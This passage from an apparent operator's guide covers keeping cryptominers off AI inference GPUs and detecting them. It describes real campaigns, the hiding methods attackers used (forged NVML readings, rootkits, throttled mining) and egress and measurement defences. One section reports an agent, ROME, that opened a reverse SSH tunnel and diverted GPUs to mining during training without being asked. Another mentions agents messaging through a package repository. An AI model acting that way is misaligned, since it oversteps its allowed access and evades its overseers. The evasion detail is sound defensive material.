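The operator can limit that effect by reserving a few places for long answers. The example limits allow 384,000 tokens in the cache. Four places, each holding an 8,000-token prompt and an 8,000-token answer, need 64,000. The remaining 320,000 are enough for 32 places with the same prompt length and answers capped at 2,000 tokens. Most users would then wait at most 40 seconds for a place to become free, and the few who need more tokens could choose a "long answer" option. The long places would need a longer deadline, perhaps six minutes, because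 a request could wait 160 seconds for a place and then take another 160 to answer.

Two accounts with two requests each could fill all four long places for about 28 minutes before their quotas ran out. Other users would still get ordinary answers during that time. With fair scheduling among the long requests, an honest user with little usage that day would normally go ahead of the attacker's next request and wait no more than 160 seconds. The arrangement works less well for a service whose users mostly want long answers, such as reports or solutions to mathematical problems. That service needs more long places, so its operator would have to either serve fewer users at a time or add a second GPU.

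## Keeping cryptominers off the GPUs

Token caps, quotas and deadlines limit only the work that reaches the inference engine. A cryptominer runs as a separate program on the same machine, so it can use the hardware all day without sending the engine any requests. The operator has to keep the miner from starting, or at least from earning anything.

### Why mining pays on stolen machines

A cryptocurrency network pays people for computing hashes. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and the network rewards whoever finds an input whose hash falls below a threshold. There is no known shortcut, so miners try one input after another. The network adjusts the threshold to keep the total reward steady, however many machines take part. Monero, the coin cryptojackers usually mine, pays 0.6 coins about every two minutes, or 432 a day, and a miner with a millionth of the network's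 computing power earns about a millionth of that. Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the reward among them.

Because the total reward is fixed, each new machine reduces everyone else's share. More machines join until mining is barely profitable even for people with very cheap electricity. Renting a cloud server costs far more than the electricity it uses, since the price also covers the hardware, the building and the provider's profit. A renter would therefore lose money on every coin, but a thief pays none of these costs.

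The best-known estimate of the damage is that the victim pays $53 for every dollar the attacker earns. It comes from the *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* by Sysdig, a cloud security company, and concerns a single attacker, TeamTNT. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains the calculation. Sysdig's researchers searched samples of TeamTNT's software for the wallets that collected its earnings and found ten. These had received about 40 XMR (the unit of Monero), worth a little over $8,100 at prices from around April 2022. The researchers also estimated that mining 1 XMR on servers rented from Amazon Web Services costs about $11,000, the median across many configurations. That puts the cost of mining all the coins at about $430,000.

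The ratio is the $11,000 cost of mining one Monero coin divided by the coin's price of roughly $207. It does not come from victims' actual bills, and the number of coins mined does not affect it. If Monero had been worth $400 and mining had cost the same, the ratio would have been about 27. A victim who owns the servers loses electricity and computing time instead of paying cloud prices. The estimate covers only mining on ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker earns from a hijacked GPU.

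Attackers may earn very little per machine. TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 devices in one campaign. If the ten wallets held all its earnings, each device brought in less than a dollar, although Lang thinks there were probably other wallets. Attackers who earn so little from each machine have to automate both finding victims and breaking in.

### Coins for CPUs and coins for GPUs

A coin's hash function largely determines which hardware can mine it profitably. Monero's function, RandomX, runs short, randomly generated programs and reads from about 2 GB of data in memory. CPUs are good at such varied work. GPUs are better at simple parallel work, so even an expensive GPU is usually slower on RandomX than a good desktop CPU. Two other coins, Conflux and Zano, use functions that suit GPUs.

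XMRig, the miner in most of the attacks described below, uses the CPU by default, so it may leave a server's GPUs idle. Attackers can turn on GPU mining, but Nvidia cards need an extra component. Lang explains that most cloud servers have no GPU, so attackers choose a coin they can mine almost anywhere, even though GPU mining would pay more. The difference in earnings has probably shrunk since Lang wrote, because Ethereum, for years the main coin for GPU miners, stopped rewarding mining in September 2022.

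A miner that runs only on the CPU still harms an inference server. The engine needs the CPU to split text into tokens, schedule batches and send answers, so if the miner takes the CPU cores, the GPU has to wait between decoding steps. Users get slower answers while the GPU looks less busy than usual, which an operator could mistake for low traffic.

A GPU miner competes directly with the model. On the example server, the engine reserves 72 of the card's 80 GB, so a miner that needs a few gigabytes can run in the remaining 8 GB. Reserving all the memory leaves no room for a miner that starts later, but if the miner starts first, the engine may get a smaller cache or fail to start.

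### Open job interfaces

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing jobs over a cluster of machines, and many companies use it for AI work. Its job interface runs any program a user submits, without requiring a login. Ray's developers did not treat this as a fault because they intended Ray for closed networks and advise users to enforce security outside the cluster. Vulnerability databases list the missing login as CVE-2023-48022.

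In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a campaign against Ray clusters that they discovered in November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent small test jobs to Ray servers across the internet and recorded which ones contacted them back. On those clusters, they submitted a job that listed every machine and used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on each one. Another program counted the CPUs and GPUs and claimed 60 per cent of them, apparently leaving the rest so that the owner would not notice. The attackers also killed rival miners and used the captured clusters to look for new victims.

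In the first wave, the attackers mined Monero with XMRig. After GitLab removed the account that hosted their files, they moved to GitHub and added Rigel, a GPU miner, using a Zano pool. They also hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring (see "Detecting a miner that hides"). GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz, who work for the security company Oligo, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024. Some of these are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed break-ins on only part of the rest.

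One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent, or roughly 34 cents an hour per machine. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of an Nvidia A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, about ten times as much, so most of the machines probably had no GPU. Mining on the whole cluster for a year would earn the attackers about $57,000, at Sysdig's 2022 ratio of about $1 mined for every $53 of cloud cost.

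When Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote, Ray had no fixed version, so the operator had to close the interface. The operator can have Ray listen only on a private network address and set the firewall to refuse all other connections. Anyscale, Ray's developer, publishes a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are reachable from outside. People who need the dashboard remotely can connect through a virtual private network or a proxy that requires a login. These restrictions are less convenient for staff, and they do not stop an attacker who already controls a computer inside the network.

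Using a firewall at the network's edge to refuse incoming connections by default is safer than configuring each program separately. The firewall protects even a Ray cluster that a researcher starts for an afternoon's test without reading its security instructions.

### Gateways with known flaws

LiteLLM is a gateway that sends applications' requests to different model providers. An operator may install it to check and limit requests, but it can also give an attacker a way in. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* covers a campaign that began in April 2026. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one person's control. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, named the malware PoeLLM. Most victims appeared to be running vulnerable versions of programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama, and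 hundreds ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF.

The malware runs two miners, XMRig and Iron, and connects to Kryptex, a Russian mining pool. It finds its control server through a poem on GitHub. It takes four words from fixed places in the poem and looks up a number for each, and the four numbers form an IP address. The attacker can redirect every infected machine to a new server by changing the four words.

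The attackers probably entered LiteLLM through a feature for testing connections to outside tools, which ran a command supplied in the request without checking whether the sender was an administrator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, LiteLLM's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-42271, in April. Widespread scanning began in May, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June. Operators who promptly installed the fixed version, 1.83.7, would have closed this route before the scanning started. Black Lotus Labs did not explain how the attackers entered Ollama servers, so it is unclear which Ollama update, if any, would have stopped them.

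Microsoft (2026) investigated a separate LiteLLM break-in and concluded that the attacker probably exploited the same flaw. The intruder copied the gateway's keys, installed mining software and loaded a Linux module that lets XMRig tune the processor. A login alone might not have protected LiteLLM, because on some servers an attacker without an account could reach the flaw through a second one in Starlette, the web library that LiteLLM uses. In another case, the attacker probably bypassed the login of Kestra, a program that runs automated workflows, then created a workflow that downloaded XMRig.

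Operators therefore need to install security updates within days, at least on any program reachable from the internet. A new version can change defaults or memory use, so it needs a short test first. During the test, a reverse proxy can block the affected endpoints, such as LiteLLM's connection test, which ordinary users never need.

Updating the software does not undo changes an attacker has already made to the machine. The ShadowRay attackers scheduled a task that downloaded their program again every 15 minutes, and the intruder on the LiteLLM server added their own login key. After a break-in, rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer than only updating it.

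### Plugins that anyone can install

ComfyUI, an image-generation program, lets users build workflows from blocks called nodes. Anyone can write a custom node in Python, and installing one means running its author's code. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes a campaign that used this feature. A scanner searched the address ranges of large cloud providers for ComfyUI servers with no login. If a server had no exploitable node, the scanner installed a malicious one through ComfyUI's package manager.

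The attackers mined Monero with XMRig on the servers' CPUs and Conflux with lolMiner on their GPUs at the same time. They also turned the servers into proxies that relay other people's internet traffic. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, found over 1,000 exposed ComfyUI servers, but as with Ray, only some of them were compromised. The Hacker News (2026), which reported the findings in April, attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration that lets strangers run code through custom nodes.

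*Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* (Hernandez and Rizzo, 2025) describes a similar problem with Open WebUI, a web page for chatting with models. One owner had exposed a server by mistake, and according to Wiz (2025), a cloud security company, the page gave administrator access without a login. The attacker uploaded a Python script through the plugin system, and the script installed XMRig and T-Rex, a GPU miner.

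In a later survey, researchers from the news site Cybernews found 98 Open WebUI servers that didn't require a login, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*. Attackers had compromised 45, and 33 showed signs of compromise. If the two groups don't overlap, 20 looked clean. The sample is small, but it is better evidence of how often exposure leads to a break-in than the much larger count of Ray servers.

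Cybernews also found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone create an account. Requiring a login does little to protect such a server if new users can add plugins. SC Media's *OpenWebUI servers targeted for extensive cryptomining* links the campaign to CVE-2025-63391, a flaw that leaks technical information. Fixing that leak would not by itself stop an attacker who can upload scripts.

An operator can give ordinary users access to the chat page or the image generator and let only administrators add plugins or nodes. This will frustrate image artists, who often want to try new nodes the day they come out. They could use a separate ComfyUI server with no stored keys, no company data and a fixed monthly budget. A miner could still get onto that server, but it would not reach the production GPUs.

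### Model files that run code

A model file can start a miner even on a server that no outsider can reach, because the operator brings the file in. The main danger is the pickle inside a PyTorch file, because its instructions can call any function, including one that runs a system command.

In *Crypto Miner Attack*, Szabo and Hadad (2025) demonstrated two such files. They modified a pickle of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, so that loading it would download and start a miner. They also built a small Keras model with a Lambda layer, which can contain a Python function. The function started the miner and returned its input unchanged, so the rest of the model still worked. They point out that models normally use GPUs heavily, which makes the miner harder to notice.

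Those two files were demonstrations, but attackers do publish malicious models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites research that found 91 of them in three months of monitoring Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The paper does not break the 91 down by purpose, so they are stronger evidence that attackers use model files to run code than that they use them for mining.

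The simplest protection is to accept only formats that hold no executable code. The standard safetensors format contains only arrays and descriptive text. GGUF holds no Python code, but it can include a chat template, which is a small program, so the server should use its own template instead. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists PyTorch's save function, pickle, HDF5 and several other methods as vulnerable to code injection. In Keras models, the danger comes more from the layer description, which can include a Lambda function, than from the HDF5 data.

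If a model exists only as a pickle, the operator can convert it in the separate loading process described earlier. That process should have no network connection, GPU, passwords or keys, so a miner hidden in the file could not download anything or send out its results. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has refused most pickle instructions by default. Current versions of Keras refuse Lambda code in .keras files unless the user turns off a safety setting. Operators should leave both protections on, even when an old file fails to load.

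A model with safe weights can still bring harmful code, because its Hugging Face repository can include Python files that define how the model works. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs these files if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. The code then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user runs. Example commands on model pages often include the option, so an operator can enable it by copying a command.

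The option is off by default, but some new models need it until the inference engine supports their design. Waiting a few weeks is often the easiest solution. An operator who can't wait can read the Python files, pin the download to the exact version they read, and run the model without internet access.

### An agent that mined during training

A miner can also start without an outside attacker, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, an agent model from a research team affiliated with Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alerts about the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptomining. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty network setting.

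The alerts kept returning, so the team compared the alert times with the training logs. The suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. The agent had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer connect back past the firewall, and had diverted GPU capacity to mining. No prompt contained a request for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

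The matching times are good evidence that the agent's own actions started the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. The account does not include the coin, the amount mined, or any log excerpts. It also does not address the possibility that the agent installed a software package containing a hidden miner, which could leave similar traces. The incident became widely known through Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), whose headline suggests an intention that the published evidence cannot establish.

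The team responded by tightening the agent's restrictions, according to Axios, and training it on tasks that contained security traps together with examples of safe behaviour. The training may make the behaviour rarer, but operators cannot rely on it to prevent mining. An agent with a command line on a GPU server can run a miner whether it acts on its own, follows a planted instruction or installs a bad package by mistake.

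*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers whether a list of allowed hosts would have caught ROME. Checking the agent's tool records could have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that records the destination. The check would have missed a tunnel opened inside a shell command, and GPU use that did not go through a tool. A firewall outside the agent's machine is more dependable because all connections have to pass through it, whichever program opens them.

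### Limiting outgoing connections

A miner has to contact a pool, directly or through a relay server, to receive new work and return results, so it earns nothing if it cannot connect. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the addresses a service needs.

Blocking known mining pools is much weaker. TeamTNT ran a relay on its own servers, so the hijacked machines never contacted a known pool. The ShadowRay attackers used encrypted connections on port 443, which ordinary secure websites also use, so blocking by port number would not have stopped them.

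The example chat service needs very few outgoing connections, because its model runs locally:

| Program | Accepts connections from | May open connections to | Needs a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page | The internet, with a login | The gateway | No |
| Gateway | The chat page | The inference engine and its own database | No |
| Inference engine | The gateway | Nothing | Yes |
| Downloader for models and updates | Nothing | Two or three named sites | No |
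| Checker and converter for model files | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The engine reads approved model files from a folder it cannot change, so it never needs to download anything. It can answer the gateway without opening a connection of its own, since replies travel over the connection the gateway opened. If all five programs run on one machine, the operator can put each in its own container, which isolates it from the others, and give each container its own network rules.

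Allowed sites can still be misused. Several of these attackers stored their programs on GitHub, and PoeLLM's poem was there too. A server that is allowed to contact GitHub could therefore download the miner and read the poem, though it could not reach the pool. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package repository they were allowed to use for downloads. Read-only access would have prevented that.

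Agents that search the web need broad access, and allowing it on the GPU server would defeat a strict list of allowed addresses. The operator can instead run the search tool on a cheap machine without a GPU and pass only the text of the results to the agent. The list also needs maintenance, because a new feature can't connect to an unlisted address. That failure can look like an ordinary network problem, so the firewall should log each refused connection with the name of the program that attempted it.

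### Reserving the GPU for the engine

On Linux, programs reach an Nvidia GPU through device files that any user on the machine can normally open. A miner that enters through the chat page or the gateway can therefore use the GPU, although neither program needs it. Containers have no GPU access unless the operator grants it. With the arrangement in the table, an attacker who takes over the chat page could mine only on the CPU, and a limit on the container's CPU time would reduce that mining too (see "Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill").

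Nvidia's software also has a setting, `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, that hides a GPU from a program. It helps legitimate programs share a machine, but it provides no security because a miner can change it.

Some administrative privileges let an attacker bypass this protection. In the Kestra attack, the workflow program had access to the Docker socket, the interface for controlling Docker, a common container system. The attacker used it to read other containers' settings, which can include passwords. Anyone with access to the socket can usually also start a new container and give it every GPU on the machine, so a program that handles outside requests should not have that access. Programs should also run without administrator rights. XMRig can still mine without them, but it cannot load the module that tunes the processor, so it earns less.

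GPU restrictions can't help if the compromised program legitimately needs the GPU. A malicious ComfyUI node has the same GPU access as the image generator, and a job on a Ray cluster can request GPUs by design. On those systems, the firewall is more important.

### Stolen keys and borrowed models

Attackers who break into AI servers often also steal API keys, which let them run models at the victim's expense. Microsoft investigated a break-in at a server running RAGFlow, a document-search program, where the intruder set up a way to capture the keys that users entered for model providers. Microsoft saw no sign of a miner. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a botnet from July 2026 that scans ComfyUI and Ollama servers first and collects credentials and information about AI services.

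An attacker can use a stolen key from any computer without using the victim's GPUs, and the charges appear on the victim's bill from the model provider. The theft can also be more profitable than mining. At Sysdig's 2022 ratio, a miner earns about two cents for each dollar the victim pays, while the output of a stolen model account may be worth nearly its full price to someone who would otherwise have bought it.

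An attacker can also use an exposed model server without stealing a key or installing anything. Sysdig (2026) observed someone doing this on 12 June, using an Ollama server as the reasoning component of an automated hacking tool. The server ran only its usual program, so a search for miners would have found nothing. Requiring a login would have kept the attacker out, and token quotas would have limited the use because all of it passed through the model.

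Rebuilding a compromised server removes the miner, but the attacker can keep using a copied key until the operator cancels it. After any break-in, the operator should therefore replace every key the server held, even if the only visible damage was a miner. Microsoft recommends giving each team its own gateway key with a spending limit and keeping the providers' original keys in a dedicated secret store. The gateway's database also needs protection, because the LiteLLM intruder used a stolen connection string to copy keys from it.

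## Detecting a miner that hides

Firewalls and GPU restrictions can fail, for example when someone installs a malicious plugin in a program that needs the GPU, so operators also need to be able to detect a miner that is already running. This is harder on an inference server than on most machines, because heavy GPU use is normal there and some attackers falsify the readings that would reveal a miner.

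### What a miner looks like from outside

A miner repeats one calculation with different inputs, so its load and power draw barely change from hour to hour. It exchanges only short messages with its pool, usually over a long-lived connection. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* describes how the company, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, identified miners in many industries by their connections to public pools.

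Most of these signs are weaker on an inference server. Nvidia's utilisation figure is the share of recent time in which any program was running on the GPU, so one user's long answer can push it close to 100 per cent, and a miner running at the same time hardly changes it. Memory use is also a poor sign, because vLLM reserves most of the card's memory when it starts. Low network traffic doesn't distinguish mining from inference either, because a 500-token answer is only about 2 KB of text.

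The main difference between inference and mining is that inference load depends on user demand, while a miner usually keeps running. If few people send questions at 4 a.m., the GPU's power draw should fall unless a miner is running. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) measured an Nvidia L40S at about 45 W and 30 °C when idle, and at 349 W and 66 °C during continuous matrix multiplication, the main operation in language models. A service with users in every time zone, or with large overnight batch jobs, may have no quiet period in which to check for a miner.

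Benda and colleagues also claim that a miner has a signature unlike that of any legitimate work: 0 per cent utilisation, high clock speeds and a power draw of 87 W. An operator should not rely on this signature, because they tested a stand-in rather than a real miner. The stand-in drew a quarter of the power that the matrix multiplication did, which would be strange for a program meant to compute as many hashes as possible. A card can also show similar readings when a program has opened it but given it no work.

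### Recognising a miner by its load

*Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) was an early attempt to detect GPU miners by how steadily they use the hardware. It compared three XMRig configurations with a 3D design program, a game and a GPU stress test on a Windows PC with a 12 GB graphics card. The miners kept the GPU about 92 per cent busy, with a standard deviation over time below 3.1 percentage points, compared with at least 4.7 for the design program and the game. The stress test was as steady as a miner and could be told apart only by its memory use. Every miner used at least 96 per cent of the GPU's memory and held a nearly constant amount of host memory, 3.7 GB on average.

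Tanana turned these measurements into a short series of yes-or-no tests and tried them on ten more XMRig configurations and five legitimate programs. The detector found eight of the ten miners and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, a benchmark. That gives a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, but both are rough because the samples were small, and one more false alarm would have doubled the false-alarm rate.

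The two miners it missed varied their load between 60 and 90 per cent. A load spread evenly across that range has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, well above the threshold. Its average is 75 per cent, so the attacker loses less than a fifth of the work that a steady miner would do at 92 per cent.

Tanana left open whether the detector works when another GPU-heavy program, such as AI training, is running. On an inference server, vLLM fills the GPU's memory and, under constant traffic, keeps the GPU steadily busy, so the detector might mistake it for a miner. A miner sharing the card with vLLM could not get 96 per cent of the memory, so the detector would probably miss it.

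Two detectors from 2023 did better in their developers' own tests, according to Tanana. One combined measurements from the CPU with the GPU's temperature, fan speed, power and utilisation, and detected 99.86 per cent of GPU miners. The other used a sensor near the card to measure the magnetic field that mining currents produce. On 14 GPU models, it detected more than 98 per cent of miners, with a false alarm rate below 0.7 per cent. A remote attacker cannot alter an external sensor, but the operator has to install and connect one for every server.

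In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested what happens when someone tries to fool such a detector. They wanted to help regulators find unreported AI training, but 36 of their 1,404 test runs were cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which most GPU monitoring tools use, including Nvidia's own nvidia-smi command. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent.

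If a mining detector had that false-alarm rate and judged each 30-second window separately, it would raise about 88 false alarms a day for one GPU that isn't mining. The operator could ignore warnings that last less than an hour, but an overnight job that summarises thousands of documents can look like a miner for longer than that.

Rahman and Tajdari then let an attacker and a defender take turns for five rounds. In the second round, the original classifier recognised between 0 and 91 per cent of the disguised training runs, depending on the disguise. After retraining on examples of those disguises, it recognised all of them. In the last round, when the attacker knew how the classifier worked, the classifier recognised only 43 to 87 per cent of runs with disguises it had not seen before. A miner can always hide better by mining less. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 prediction that this would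 work but reduce the attacker's profit, which fits Tanana's two missed miners.

### Tracing system calls back to a model

An operator may be able to catch a miner inside a model file before the file reaches the inference server. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built ModelShield, which runs a model in a test environment and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file, start a process or connect to another computer. Loading a single PyTorch model can cause thousands of these calls, mostly from PyTorch itself and the GPU software, so the operator can't tell from a plain list which ones the model caused.

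ModelShield solves this by wrapping the functions that load and run models. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper stores a label in the kernel for the thread that called it. Small monitoring programs inside the kernel then attach the label to every system call from that thread. Any thread or process that the labeled thread starts inherits the label.

ModelShield compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, of which 83 describe information theft and seven describe cryptojacking. Each pattern is an ordered series of steps, and related steps must involve the same file or connection, so a file read followed by an unrelated download does not count as theft. For mining, ModelShield also looks for a long, repeated exchange of messages, like the one between a miner and its pool.

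Ali and Case tested it on a public collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files. It raised no false alarms but found only 47 of the malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful; some only printed a message, for example. Nine needed software or an operating system that the test environment lacked, four had faults that stopped them, and one contained no malicious code. Installing the missing packages raised the number found to 52.

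Ali and Case say that none of the misses was a classification error, because ModelShield reported every malicious pattern it observed. This is a fair account of the test files, but a real miner can also behave harmlessly while it is being monitored. If it waits for a certain date or the thousandth request, a test with a median length of 12.3 seconds is likely to miss it. PickleScan, which searches a file for dangerous functions without running it, found 79 of the 84 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. An operator can use both tools and examine any file that either one flags.

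ModelShield also scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. Ali and Case describe two as real malware. One gave an outsider remote control of the computer, and the other collected information about it and sent it out. The scan is therefore weak evidence of how well the seven mining patterns work. Ali and Case also assume that the attacker does not already control the kernel, and ModelShield does not examine miners that enter by another route, such as an open job interface.

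### How miners hide on the machine

Many alerts trigger only above a fixed level of processor use, so attackers can avoid them by using less. The ShadowRay miners used only about 60 per cent of the CPU, which would never have triggered an alert set at 80 per cent. Their names also made them look like ordinary Linux kernel processes, according to The Hacker News' *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* (2025). The attackers hid their GPU use from Ray's own records too. Those records cannot replace measuring GPU use, because Ray's scheduler tracks the GPUs that jobs request, which may differ from the GPUs they use.

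Some miners leave no file for a disk scan to find. The security company Group-IB investigated a campaign in 2026 in which a modified XMRig deleted its own program file after starting and kept running from memory. The attackers also stopped logging services and labelled the mining traffic to resemble a web application's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts*.

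Checking the machine by hand can mislead too. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* describes a Windows campaign in which the program that started the miner also killed it whenever analysis tools were running. An administrator who opened such a tool to find out why the computer was slow would have seen the problem disappear.

### REF3364: a GPU that appeared idle

In late October 2026, attackers went further and falsified the GPU's readings. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of the security company Elastic, tracks this activity as REF3364, and The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) summarises its report. The attackers entered through an exposed Ray job agent, listed the GPUs with nvidia-smi, and sent the list to their server. After gaining administrator rights, they installed a set of programs that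 Elastic calls SANSAR, which starts XMRig on the CPU and another miner, SRBMiner-MULTI, on the GPU. SANSAR receives commands over Tor, a network that hides where a connection leads.

Two other components hid the miners. One was a rootkit, kernel code that changes what the operating system shows to other programs. It concealed processes, folders and network connections, and its name, acpi_thermal_mgr, makes it look like a part of Linux that manages temperature. The other was a wrapper around NVML. When a monitoring tool queried the GPU's state, the wrapper removed selected processes from the results and reported utilisation as 0 per cent. It also replaced the temperature with a random value between 36 and 46 °C and the power draw with one between 100 and 200 W.

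This defeats any detector that reads the GPU through NVML on the same machine, however accurate it was in tests. Tanana had considered nvidia-smi low-level enough to get past some miners' tricks, such as going idle when a user opens the Windows Task Manager. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method depends on genuine readings, because someone who controls the software can return forged ones. The problem extends to the hardware. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to record their own use.

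The forged values were not fully consistent. An idle L40S draws about 45 W, so 0 per cent utilisation at 100 to 200 W for days would be odd on that card. The contradiction is plainer on an inference server, because the gateway would be counting new tokens while the GPU appeared to do no work. An alert for that combination is easy to add and would have caught this version of the wrapper, but it would not catch one that replayed genuine readings from an ordinary day.

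### Readings that the server cannot change

The operator therefore needs measurements from outside the server, and several of them, because a miner can avoid each one separately.

| Measurement | Where to take it | Sign of a miner | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | A metered plug or power strip | High power while the gateway has no requests | A miner that runs only during busy hours |
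| Outgoing connections | A separate firewall, or the cloud provider's network logs | A connection that the engine has no reason to open | Traffic relayed through a permitted site |
| Cloud bill | The provider's billing records | Extra machines or hours | Mining on a machine that runs all day anyway |
| Timed test | Another computer | The same test takes longer than before | A miner that pauses when requests arrive |

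**Power.** Rahman and Tajdari used an ordinary smart plug to check the power readings from a desktop GPU in 49 of their workloads. The plug measures the whole computer, so the operator must first record what a clean server draws with the model loaded and no requests. If that is 300 W and the same server later draws 550 W in a quiet hour, something is using an extra 250 W, whatever NVML shows. Someone who rents a virtual machine usually cannot measure its power and must rely more on the other three methods.

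**Network logs.** In the arrangement described earlier, the inference engine opens no connections, so even one long-lived outgoing connection is a reason to investigate. A connection to Tor is suspicious on almost any inference server. Help Net Security explains that Black Lotus Labs first found the PoeLLM botnet through its network data, when a hijacked device contacted the attackers' server and then started scanning for other victims. The server's own logs should go to another machine as they are produced, as Group-IB also recommends, so that an intruder cannot erase them later.

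Missing readings should also cause an alert, because an attacker may be able to crash the software that reports them. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter publishes GPU readings over the network for monitoring systems to collect, and researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed them to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), about a quarter also exposed debugging functions. An attacker without an account could crash the exporter by sending these functions enough requests to use up its memory. The exposed readings also show how busy each GPU is, which could help an attacker choose one its owner rarely uses. Only the monitoring system should be able to reach the exporter.

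### GPU-hours paid for and tokens served

For a service that rents GPUs by the hour and adds machines as traffic grows, the operator can compare the bill with the work the gateway counted. Suppose that in several clean weeks, each GPU-hour on the bill corresponds to about 4 million output tokens. The example server could produce at most 5.76 million an hour, with 32 answers running at 50 tokens a second, so 4 million allows for some idle time. The following month, one week looks like this:

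| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Output tokens the gateway counted | 1,200 million |
| GPU-hours this should take, at 4 million tokens each | 300 |
| GPU-hours on the bill | 420 |
| Unexplained GPU-hours | 120 |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $360 |

Output per GPU-hour has fallen from 4 million tokens to less than 2.9 million. A miner could have caused this by slowing the engine, so that the service started more machines to keep up, or an intruder could have started machines directly. The cause could also be innocent, such as longer prompts, a slower engine version, or a setting that keeps idle machines running.

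Comparing the figures hour by hour helps separate these causes. Suppose the gateway counted 2 million tokens between 3 and 4 a.m., which is half an hour's work for one GPU, but the bill lists four machines for that hour. Longer prompts probably don't explain the difference. The operator can then check whether the service failed to switch off the extra machines or something else was using them.

The comparison does not work for the example chat service, which has one server that is always on. Its 10,000 daily answers of 500 tokens total 5 million tokens, which the server could produce in about 52 minutes with a full batch. A miner could use the GPU for most of the remaining 23 hours without lowering the daily token count.

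On such a server, the operator can run a timed test from another computer. For example, 32 simultaneous requests that each produce exactly 1,000 tokens take about 20 seconds on the clean server. If a miner takes a third of the GPU's time, the same test takes about 30 seconds. The operator should run the test at irregular times and when there is little other traffic, because real users' requests also slow it. A miner that pauses for every request would pass the test, but it would have to mine during quiet periods, when its power use would show on the meter.

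### Checking the library and rebuilding the server

If the outside measurements disagree with the server's own readings, the operator next checks the monitoring library, NVML, by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of the same version in Nvidia's official package. The operator must also check which file the monitoring tools load, because a wrapper can intercept calls to the original library without changing its file. Running the tools in a container does not avoid the problem, since Nvidia's container software normally supplies the host's copy of the library.

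A rootkit can also hide files or show false contents, so a check on the running server can find a problem but cannot prove that the server is clean. The operator can check more reliably by starting the server from a trusted USB drive or attaching its disk to another machine. This takes the server out of service for perhaps an hour, so a single slow timing test does not justify it. Two independent signs usually do, such as high power use at night and an unexplained network connection.

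An operator who finds an altered library or a rootkit should treat the whole server as lost. Killing the miner (see "Enforcing limits from outside the process, and restarting after a kill") stops the waste but does not remove the attacker. SANSAR puts a loader into the boot image, the small temporary system that Linux starts from, so the rootkit can return at every restart. According to Censys, the malware in the ComfyUI campaign had three independent ways to revive itself after someone removed the miner. The attackers Group-IB investigated had set up scheduled tasks under several ordinary user accounts, so the miner came back after a clean-up of the administrator account.

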